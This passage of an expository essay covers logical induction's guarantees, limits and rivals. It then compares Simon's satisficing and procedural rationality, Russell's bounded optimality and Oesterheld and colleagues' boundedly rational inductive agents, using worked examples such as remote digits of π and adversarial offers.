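The firm's orders are continuous, so this adjustment is too, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't make money. The exact prices may not be fractions that a program can write down, so MarketMaker searches through sets of fractions until it finds one at which the firm's orders on day *n* gain at most 2^(−*n*) dollars in any world. Over all days the firm gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. The firm therefore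 doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any trader on the list.

### What inexploitable prices are like

Theorems about logical inductors mostly have the same kind of proof. If the prices lacked some good property, a polynomial-time trader could make unlimited money from the defect. (The sketches here ignore continuity, which the full proofs have to respect.)

The price of every sentence converges to a limit. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high, making at least 20 cents a share each time. The Bayesian whose beliefs Demski's troll pushed up and down forever would lose unlimited money to this trader. The limiting prices are also coherent, and the limiting price of an undecidable sentence is never 0 or 1. If the price of one sank towards zero, a trader could buy a share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents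 and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1, and there would always be a plausible world in which every share was worth $1.

A logical inductor can learn to trust theorems before it sees their proofs, a property called *provability induction*. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms can't prove this in general. Let the *n*th sentence be "on input *n*, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Running the program proves each sentence, but the run may take far longer than *n* days. The price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* still approaches $1. If it were below 90 cents infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy one share, wait for the proof and collect at least 10 cents of profit, never having more than $1 at risk. The same holds for any sequence of theorems that a program can write down in polynomial time, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues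 compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the next ones.

She also learns how sentences are related. The prices of "the program outputs 0", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" on input *n* come to add up to about $1 by day *n*, even if she has no idea which is true.

*Pseudorandom frequencies.* Suppose the *n*th sentence says that a certain digit of π is a 7, and the digit's position grows so fast that nobody could compute the digit by day *n*. Assume also that no polynomial-time rule, even one that depends continuously on the market's prices, can pick out a subsequence in which sevens are more or less common than one in ten. Then the price on day *n* approaches 10 cents. If it were below 9 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy on those days. Buying when the price is below 9 cents is itself such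 a rule, so a tenth of the trader's shares would pay $1. Ten shares would cost at most 90 cents and return $1 on average. (The trader has to limit how many bets it has open at once, because the digits take so long to compute.) The criterion therefore implies Savage's answer of 10 per cent and, in the long run, excludes the 99 per cent that Hacking's rule allows.

The formal language can describe computer programs, including the one that sets the prices, so the reasoner has beliefs about her own beliefs. These become accurate over time, and the price of a sentence stating that its own price is below 50 cents approaches 50 cents. She also trusts her later judgement. Roughly, if she supposes that she will later give a claim a probability above 95 per cent, her current probability for it under that supposition is at least 95 per cent. The exact theorem allows her to disagree with her future self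 about paradoxical sentences.

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 desiderata for reasoning under logical uncertainty, most of them from earlier writers. They designed their algorithm to meet only the first and the twelfth, and proved that the ten in between follow from those two.

| A good reasoner's probabilities should | Logical inductor |
|---|---|
| 1. be computable | Yes |
| 2. become coherent in the limit | Yes |
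| 3. be roughly coherent before that | Yes |
| 4. match how often similar claims are true | Yes |
| 5. be well calibrated | Yes, with exceptions |
| 6. avoid extremes where there is no proof | Yes, in the limit |
| 7. give any consistent theory with listable axioms a positive probability | Yes, in the limit |
| 8. predict observations as well as an ideal inductive method | Yes, in the limit |
| 9. allow conditional probabilities | Yes |
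| 10. be accurate about themselves | Yes |
| 11. reflect trust in her later beliefs | Yes |
| 12. be safe from Dutch books in practice | Yes |
| 13. approach certainty in a general claim as examples accumulate | No |
| 14. be efficient to compute | No |
| 15. focus on claims that matter to a decision | No |
| 16. give sensible answers about impossible suppositions | Unclear |
| 17. let old evidence support a new theory | Unclear |

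The thirteenth is Gaifman's condition, which no computable method can combine with the second.

### What the criterion does not guarantee

The theorems describe what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one after its prices are changed on finitely many days. The reasoner could price every sentence at zero for the first trillion days and still qualify. The theory therefore does not require her to give 10 per cent to the claim about the 87,653rd digit of π on any particular day.

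Statisticians also rely on results that hold only in the limit, but Mercier and colleagues observe, in their criticism of limit-computable probabilities, that large-sample statistics comes with guarantees about how fast estimates converge. No program could provide such a guarantee for every sentence priced by a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic. If a program could compute a day after which each price stays within a given distance of its limit, it could also compute the limiting probabilities. No program can do that, because those probabilities are coherent with Peano arithmetic. The same argument applies to every computable reasoner whose beliefs become coherent in the limit, so this is hardly a fault of the logical induction algorithm.

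The algorithm is also extremely slow, because MarketMaker finds its prices by brute-force search. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Andrew Critch, one of those colleagues, and David Krueger point out that the theory gives no upper bound on a reasoner's abilities and no usable estimate of the computing power a reasoner needs. The criterion sets only a minimum standard, so a reasoner who far exceeds it is also a logical inductor. The theory therefore can't help predict what an AI system will be unable to work out by next year.

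*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, says that limiting traders to polynomial time is "not crucial to the definition". The limit doesn't guarantee practical efficiency, since it allows a trader that takes *n*^100 steps. A stricter limit, such as *n*² steps, would make the reasoner faster but less capable. Polynomials are convenient because combining polynomial-time procedures gives another one. For example, if a program can list a sequence of theorems in polynomial time, it can also list every second one, so the reasoner learns to believe two new theorems a day as well as one. This is a good answer to the objection that the theorems depend on an arbitrary choice, but it leaves open which limit suits a given machine.

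The algorithm also has no way to prioritize questions that matter, and assigns probabilities to whatever sentences its traders trade on. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) addresses choice rather than belief, with a theory of agents that repeatedly face decision problems and aren't logically omniscient.

For an agent that has to choose, the most serious gap may be the sixteenth desideratum, which concerns counterpossible questions. These ask what would follow if something impossible were true. For example, a mathematician can sensibly say that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, some elliptic curves would not be modular. An agent that knows its own code asks a counterpossible question whenever it considers an action it provably won't take, as in the five-and-ten problem.

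The reasoner can calculate the probability of A given B by dividing the price of "A and B" by the price of B. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that prices conditioned on B form a logical inductor over the original theory with B added. But if B is impossible, the deductive process eventually refutes it, and from then on no plausible world contains B. Traders then have no world in which to make or lose money, so any conditional prices satisfy the criterion. The reasoner's conditional probabilities might be reasonable before the refutation, but nothing guarantees it, and Garrabrant and colleagues call this case "interesting but unclear".

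### Whether the reasoner is embedded

The reasoner in this theory is much more like Emmy than AIXI is. An ordinary computer with enough time and memory could run its algorithm. The reasoner can also think about itself without contradiction. It doesn't need realizability, because a trader gains influence by finding mistakes in the reasoner's prices, without having to describe the whole world correctly.

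But she needs more computing power than the traders she is safe from, just as AIXI needs more than its environments. To set the prices for day *n*, she has to run the first *n* traders and then search for prices that defeat their combined strategy. A bookie who can run her algorithm faster than she can is therefore able to beat her. Let χ be the sentence "my price tomorrow will be below 50 cents". Once she understands such sentences, she prices χ at about 50 cents today. The bookie computes tomorrow's price precisely enough to see whether it is below 50 cents, then buys or sells today and makes about 50 cents. He can do this every day. His strategy is continuous, since his order doesn't depend on today's price, but it isn't on her list of traders because it takes too long to compute.

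Two reasoners of this kind can't both guard against each other, because each would have to run the other. Meulemans and colleagues deal with a similar circularity in their theory of embedded agents, where an oracle has to answer questions about a predictor that depends on the oracle. They also use a fixed point, in a space that contains both oracles and predictors, but the resulting predictor can't run without the oracle.

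Time is also a problem, because a "day" in the theory is a step in a sequence and lasts as long as the calculation requires. The deductive process does not move to the next step until the reasoner finishes, but Emmy's surroundings would keep changing while she calculated.

### Successors and rivals

Logical induction is still a standard reference ten years on. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, introduces it as "one answer" to the question of how to give probabilities to unproved statements. The question comes up there because of programs that cooperate only if they can prove something about each other. Their search either finds a proof within its budget or doesn't, so they have no way to treat a statement as merely likely.

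A different approach gets stronger results on calibration. Suppose a logical inductor faces a sequence in which sentence 1 depends on whether one remote digit of π is even, sentences 2 to 11 all depend on a second digit, sentences 12 to 111 on a third, and sentences 112 to 1,111 on a fourth. If it can't predict the digits, it should give every sentence a probability of 50 per cent. But if the fourth digit is even, at least 1,000 of the first 1,111 sentences are true, and the inductor looks badly calibrated. After the next cluster of 10,000, it may look just as bad in the other direction. For sequences like this, Garrabrant and colleagues prove only that the inductor's average error comes back arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. They prove that the error converges to zero if the inductor learns whether earlier sentences were true before assigning a probability to the next.

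In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) proves that a predictor using a reflective oracle converges on every sequence. The argument resembles the one about traders. Kusum turns a strategy for betting against the forecasts into a rival hypothesis, and no hypothesis in the predictor's class can outperform the predictor by more than a fixed amount. The predictor also learns partial patterns, such as "every second bit repeats the one before", even when an adversary picks the other bits. Kusum's setting is easier in one respect, because the predictor sees each outcome before making its next forecast. The result also depends on an oracle that no program can fully replace.

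The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, disagrees more fundamentally with logical induction about where probabilities should come from. A logical inductor relies on whichever traders have done well so far, regardless of how they choose their trades. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues proposed estimating quantities from heuristic arguments, which fall short of proof. Their basic principle is to presume that two quantities are independent until someone gives an argument that they aren't. For example, about one in 14 numbers near a million is prime, so a first estimate is that *n* and *n* + 2 are both prime about one time in 200. Noticing that *n* + 2 is odd whenever *n* is odd raises the estimate.

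*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes heuristic estimation as deductive and logical induction as inductive. A heuristic estimate comes with an argument that other people can inspect, and it could be useful for a new kind of question, where no trader has a relevant record. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that the way their algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent". But they have an exact criterion and a program that provably meets it, whereas Christiano and colleagues were still asking whether anyone could formalize heuristic estimation.

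## How Simon's bounded rationality compares

Herbert Simon's work on the limits of rational choice began with people rather than logic, when he studied how Milwaukee ran its playgrounds in the mid-1930s. Two officials who agreed about the aims of the programme kept quarrelling over how to split the money between maintenance and play leaders. According to Simon's economics books, they should have shifted money until the last dollar did as much good in one as in the other. Simon (1978) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, that they couldn't do this because nobody could measure how much good a dollar did in either. He later taught both psychology and computer science in Pittsburgh, as McSweeney notes in *Introduction to A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*.

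### Good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon tried to replace "economic man", who knows his options and can compute which is best, with a chooser who has the knowledge and computing power of a real organism. He treated the chooser's own limits as part of the situation she faces. She can't choose to act on a calculation she has no time to finish, just as she can't choose to arrive somewhere faster than she can run.

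In one of Simon's examples, a woman selling her house decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches it. Simon called this threshold her aspiration level, and later named the method satisficing, which means searching until an option meets a set standard and then taking it. If she must answer each offer before seeing the next, she never gets to choose between $16,000 and $25,000, even though, as an economist might point out, she would prefer $25,000.

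Aspiration levels change with experience. They rise when good options are easy to find and fall when good options are hard to find, so a seller who starts too high will usually come down to a price she can get. A person can also have several aspiration levels at once. Someone comparing jobs can look for a high enough salary and a mild enough climate without deciding how many dollars a warm winter is worth.

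Satisficing can save an enormous amount of work. From a typical position in the middle of a chess game, the next sixteen moves can be played in about 10^24 ways. When Simon looked for a clearly winning line instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of two test positions. This works only if a player can recognise enough winning positions, which depends on the game as well as the player.

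Simon therefore saw rationality partly as a fit between a mind and its surroundings. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) built a research programme on this idea, which they call ecological rationality. One simple rule they study relies on recognition. For example, someone who has heard of only one of two cities can guess that it is the larger one, and will usually be right if large cities are in the news more often.

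### Why not count the cost of searching?

A satisficer might just be an optimiser who counts the cost of searching. The economist George Stigler took this view in 1961. In his example, someone buying a second-hand car should keep visiting sellers until another visit would cost more than she expects it to save.

Simon had already worked out the optimal policy for his house seller. Suppose she gets one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and must sell by the third. On the third day she will take any offer, so she expects $15,000. On the second day she should refuse anything below $15,000, so she expects $16,000 if she reaches that day. On the first day she should refuse anything below $16,000. In general, the lowest offer she accepts each day should equal what she expects to get if she waits.

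To use Stigler's method, the seller needs the probabilities of all the later offers. Simon objected that real organisms generally don't know such probabilities, or what further searching will cost them. The method also adds another calculation to a situation that was already too complicated for the seller to optimise.

Estimating the value of another day's search takes time, so a seller who wants to optimise the whole process must also decide how long to spend on the estimate. That decision requires another estimate, and so on without end. This regress makes it easy to understand Savage's fear that accounting for the effort of thinking might lead to paradox. A satisficer avoids the regress because she stops when an offer reaches her aspiration level, without estimating what she would gain by continuing.

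Simon allowed that a satisficer might adjust her aspiration level rationally, and that in the long run her choices might even match the optimum with search costs included. But she has to follow some rule without first calculating whether it is worth following. Simon's seller, for example, starts with a high price, watches the offers and adjusts, "without ever making probability calculations".

### Outcomes and procedures

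In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon distinguished two meanings of "rational". Behaviour is substantively rational if it is the right way to achieve a goal in the circumstances, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. For example, a salesman who has to visit 20 cities and return home has about 6 × 10^16 possible routes, and only the shortest is substantively rational. But if he uses a good method and quickly finds a fairly short route, he is procedurally rational.

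Simon thought computers would never find the shortest route through a large number of points. Mathematicians have since found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of points, though no known method is fast on every map. This weakens Simon's view less than it seems to, because he expected advice about decision-making to change as methods and computers improved.

Simon also saw the connection with logical omniscience. He wrote, "For an omniscient being, there are no questions of computational efficiency." Standard probability theory describes such a being, so it has no place for procedural rationality.

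### Simon and MIRI

MIRI's researchers made little use of Simon's work. Garrabrant and colleagues cite him in passing when they say that a good reasoner should be efficient, and again in a survey of related work, but they borrow none of his theory. Demski and Garrabrant don't cite him.

One reason may be that the two sides attribute the limits to different causes. Simon wrote that there is "no logical reason" why people can't find the best solution to most of their problems. It is an empirical fact that the world is complicated and people think slowly, one step at a time, so a faster brain or a simpler world would make the problem smaller. Emmy's limits are harder to remove. However fast she thinks, she can't hold an exact model of a world that contains her, and no program can settle every question of arithmetic.

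Simon's theory and the logical induction criterion also judge different things. Simon looks at how someone searched, and would criticise a salesman who found a short route by trying routes at random for a month. The logical induction criterion applies to a sequence of probabilities, whatever produced them, and Garrabrant and colleagues' own algorithm meets it by brute force. The criterion requires that no polynomial-time trader can exploit the reasoner, which a logical inductor achieves only over an infinite sequence of days. A satisficer selling a house is held to her own aspiration level, which may be too low, but she meets it on the day she sells.

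The programmes also have different aims, which affects how they treat mistakes. In one experiment Simon describes, people guess the next symbol in a random sequence that is 70 per cent Xs and 30 per cent Os. They would be right 70 per cent of the time if they always guessed X. Instead they look for patterns and guess X about 70 per cent of the time, so they are right only 58 per cent of the time. A theory of how people choose has to explain this behaviour, which a theory of ideal reasoning can dismiss as an error. But Simon wanted to give advice as well as describe people, and in 1955 he hoped his definitions would help with the design of computers.

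### The best program for a machine

In the 1990s the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed bounded optimality, which keeps the idea of an optimum but applies it to programs instead of actions. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine does better in the same class of environments. If *L* is the set of programs that can run on machine *M*, and *V* is how well a program does on average in environments *E*, then the boundedly optimal program is

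$$\ell^* = \arg\max_{\ell \in L} V(\ell, M, E).$$

Suppose an answer loses 5 cents of its value for every second it takes. One program finds an answer worth 60 cents in one second, and another finds an answer worth 90 cents in ten seconds. The first is better, because it earns 55 cents and the second earns 40. On a machine ten times as fast, the second earns 85 cents and the first just under 60.

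Russell had also worked with Eric Wefald on how an agent can reason about what to compute. They treated a computation as an action that takes time and is worth doing if it is likely enough to improve the agent's eventual choice. An agent that did this reasoning perfectly would face the regress, but a boundedly optimal program doesn't have to justify its use of time. If a program spends too long thinking about how long to think, it scores worse than some other program and so isn't boundedly optimal.

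The designer faces the problem instead. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that boundedly optimal programs are generally hard to design, and that the designer may run into the same paradoxes as the agent. Demski and Garrabrant object similarly to a proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which a very intelligent designer chooses an agent to put into the world. They say embedded agents lack "the luxury of stepping outside of the universe" to decide how to think.

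### Agents that test promises

Oesterheld and colleagues propose the boundedly rational inductive agent, which learns inside the world. In each round, the agent picks one option from a finite set and estimates its reward, then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a specific reward in every round. The hypotheses can be any programs that run within a given time limit.

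The agent has to meet two conditions. The first is *no overestimation*. If *e*ₜ is its estimate in round *t* and *r*ₜ is its reward, then

$$\limsup_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (e_t - r_t) \leq 0,$$

so in the long run its estimates are not too high on average. An agent could satisfy this by always estimating zero, so the second condition, *coverage*, requires it to take better promises seriously. Whenever a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate, the agent counts as rejecting it. The agent may reject a hypothesis infinitely often only if it has evidence against it, which it gets by following the hypothesis's recommendation in a set of test rounds *M*. If *h*ₜ is what the hypothesis promised in round *t*, its record is

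$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \leq T} (r_t - h_t),$$

and over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis, this record must fall without limit.

An auction can produce such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder and adopts its promise as the estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 and delivers 0.5 loses 0.4 every time it wins, so it soon runs out of money. Small allowances let it bid again later, in case its advice has improved. Each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit over time, but the total allowance per round shrinks to zero, so the agent's average overestimation cannot stay above zero.

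The estimate behaves much like Simon's aspiration level. It rises when a hypothesis correctly predicts a higher reward and falls when rewards are lower than expected. Simon left the adjustment rule vague, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues can prove a lower bound on the long-run average reward under theirs. If one option in each round guarantees a certain reward, and a program can quickly identify that option and compute the guarantee, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least as high as the average guarantee.

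The agent also needs much less computation than the logical induction algorithm. Its running time exceeds that of its hypotheses only by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. Except in trivial cases, though, it still takes longer than its hypotheses, so it can't include itself among them. Unlike logical induction, it doesn't guarantee that its beliefs are consistent with one another, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version could.

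### A very remote digit of π

Suppose option A pays $1 if the 10^100th binary digit of π is 1 and nothing if it is 0, while option B pays 60 cents either way. Every known method of finding the digit would take more steps than all the world's computers will ever perform. Most people would take B.

Under standard decision theory, the right choice is A if the digit is 1 and B if it is 0. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it would compute the digit and choose accordingly. Neither theory specifies what someone who can't compute the digit should do.

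A satisficer with an aspiration level of 50 cents takes B, because B is sure to satisfy her and A might pay nothing. This choice is sensible, and she needs no probabilities to make it. But if B paid 40 cents and her level were 30, she would take B for the same reason, even though A would be worth about 50 cents on average. Simon's distinction is more helpful here than his rule. If someone sees that the calculation is hopeless, recalls that about half the known binary digits are ones and takes B, their choice is procedurally rational even if the digit turns out to be 1.

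An optimiser who counts the cost of thinking can calculate what knowing the digit is worth. If she knew it, she would get $1 half the time and 60 cents the other half, or 80 cents on average. Without it she gets 60 cents, so she should spend at most 20 cents on finding out. But this calculation assigns a probability of one half to a fact that logic determines. Anyone who reasons about what to compute therefore needs some account of logical uncertainty first.

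Bounded optimality gives an odd answer for a single choice. If the digit is 1, the best program just prints "A", which any machine can run, but its designer would have to know the digit to choose it. The definition gives a more sensible answer for a large class of such bets. If no program that the machine can run predicts the digits better than chance, the best program takes B every time.

Logical inductors and inductive agents also need a sequence of problems. Suppose that in round *t* the agent chooses between 60 cents and a payment in dollars equal to the 2^*t*-th binary digit of π, and that the agent cannot compute anything in time that predicts these digits. A logical inductor will eventually give each digit about a 50 per cent chance of being 1, which makes the digit worth about 50 cents, less than the 60 cents on offer.

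The inductive agent reaches the same choice without assigning a probability. One of its hypotheses always recommends B and promises a reward of 0.6. This promise is always exactly right, so the hypothesis's record stays at zero and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some point on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least 0.6, and since it can't overestimate in the long run, its average reward must also be at least 0.6. The average reward for A is 0.5, so the agent must take B in all but a vanishing share of rounds. If the reward for B were 0.4, the agent would take A by the same reasoning, applied to hypotheses that recommend A and promise just under 0.5.

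### An offer that depends on the choice

Oesterheld and colleagues use a second problem, the Simplified Adversarial Offer, to show that logical omniscience can be contradictory as well as unrealistic. An agent chooses between a safe option that pays 0.5 and a risky option. The risky option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option in this same problem, and 0 otherwise.

A logically omniscient agent that chooses deterministically knows what its program will do. The risky option is worth 1 if the agent is going to take the safe option, and 0 if it is going to take the risky one. In either case, the agent should take the option it knows it won't choose, so no such agent can always pick the best option.

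The inductive agent learns to take the safe option. A hypothesis that recommends this option and promises a reward of 0.5 is always right, so the agent must average at least 0.5, and the risky option yields nothing whenever the agent takes it. The contradiction disappears because the theory assigns rewards only to options the agent takes.

Some will see this as avoiding the question. Learning theory usually requires an agent to have little regret, meaning that it does almost as well as if it had followed its best adviser throughout. Here the untaken option looks better every time, so a deterministic agent can't keep its regret low. An agent could do so if it had a source of randomness that the environment can't predict. Oesterheld and colleagues think it implausible to require rational agents to randomise, and show that reducing regret can mean earning less. They also reject simply maximising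 expected utility with a logical inductor's probabilities, because that brings back the problem with actions the agent won't take.

Inductive agents judge options only by what happens when they take them, which also affects what they do in Newcomb's problem. There, a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave a visible $1,000 behind. Inductive agents learn to leave the $1,000 because they do better in the rounds when they leave it. Causal decision theorists would object that the box is already full or empty, so leaving the $1,000 can't help.

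### Building agents

An engineer who has to build an agent soon has good reason to start with Simon. He and three colleagues devised a rule for setting a factory's production level when demand fluctuates. Solving the exact problem took far too much computing, so they approximated the factory's costs with a quadratic function. With that approximation, the best rule is linear and needs only the expected sales, not their whole probability distribution. The rule is optimal for the simplified factory and good enough for the real one, which Simon counted as another way to satisfice.

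Logical inductors and inductive agents can't help the factory set next month's production, because they may behave badly for any finite length of time. Oesterheld and colleagues concede that their agent need not bet sensibly "out-of-the-box". They also argue that no theory could give the best way to use ten hours of computer time on an arbitrary problem. Simon didn't need such a theory, because he designed procedures that exploited the structure of particular kinds of problems. Whether inductive agents can improve real systems is still an open question.

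But Simon's methods assume that the chooser can recognise a satisfactory option when she finds one. A seller can read the price on an offer, and a chess player can often see that a position is won. A company choosing an encryption method can't see whether the method is secure, because that may depend on a mathematical claim that nobody has proved. Even with a clear aspiration level, the company may still need to know how confident to be that a given method meets it. Satisficing doesn't supply that probability. A theory of logical uncertainty should be able to weigh the relevant evidence, such as the results of past attempts to break the method.

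Simon recognised the problem of agents that predict one another. When a few firms dominate a market, each firm's best output depends on what the others produce, which he called the "permanent and ineradicable scandal of economic theory". In the nineteenth century, Antoine Augustin Cournot had suggested that each firm assumes its rivals will keep producing what they produce now. Suppose two firms with no costs sell at a price of 12 minus their total output. Each firm's best reply to a rival's output of *q* is (12 − *q*)/2. If one firm starts alone at 6, the other replies with 3, the first moves to 4.5, the second moves to 3.75, and both approach 4. Until they reach 4, each firm wrongly assumes that the other's output will stay the same.

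Simon concluded that economists had to study how firms really decide. Oesterheld and colleagues instead prove that two inductive agents can learn to play a game against each other without contradiction, and that each will eventually average at least what it could have guaranteed itself. The agents can even learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. But the theorem allows almost any pattern of play that gives both agents more than that minimum. To predict which pattern two real firms will settle into, an economist would still have to study how they decide.
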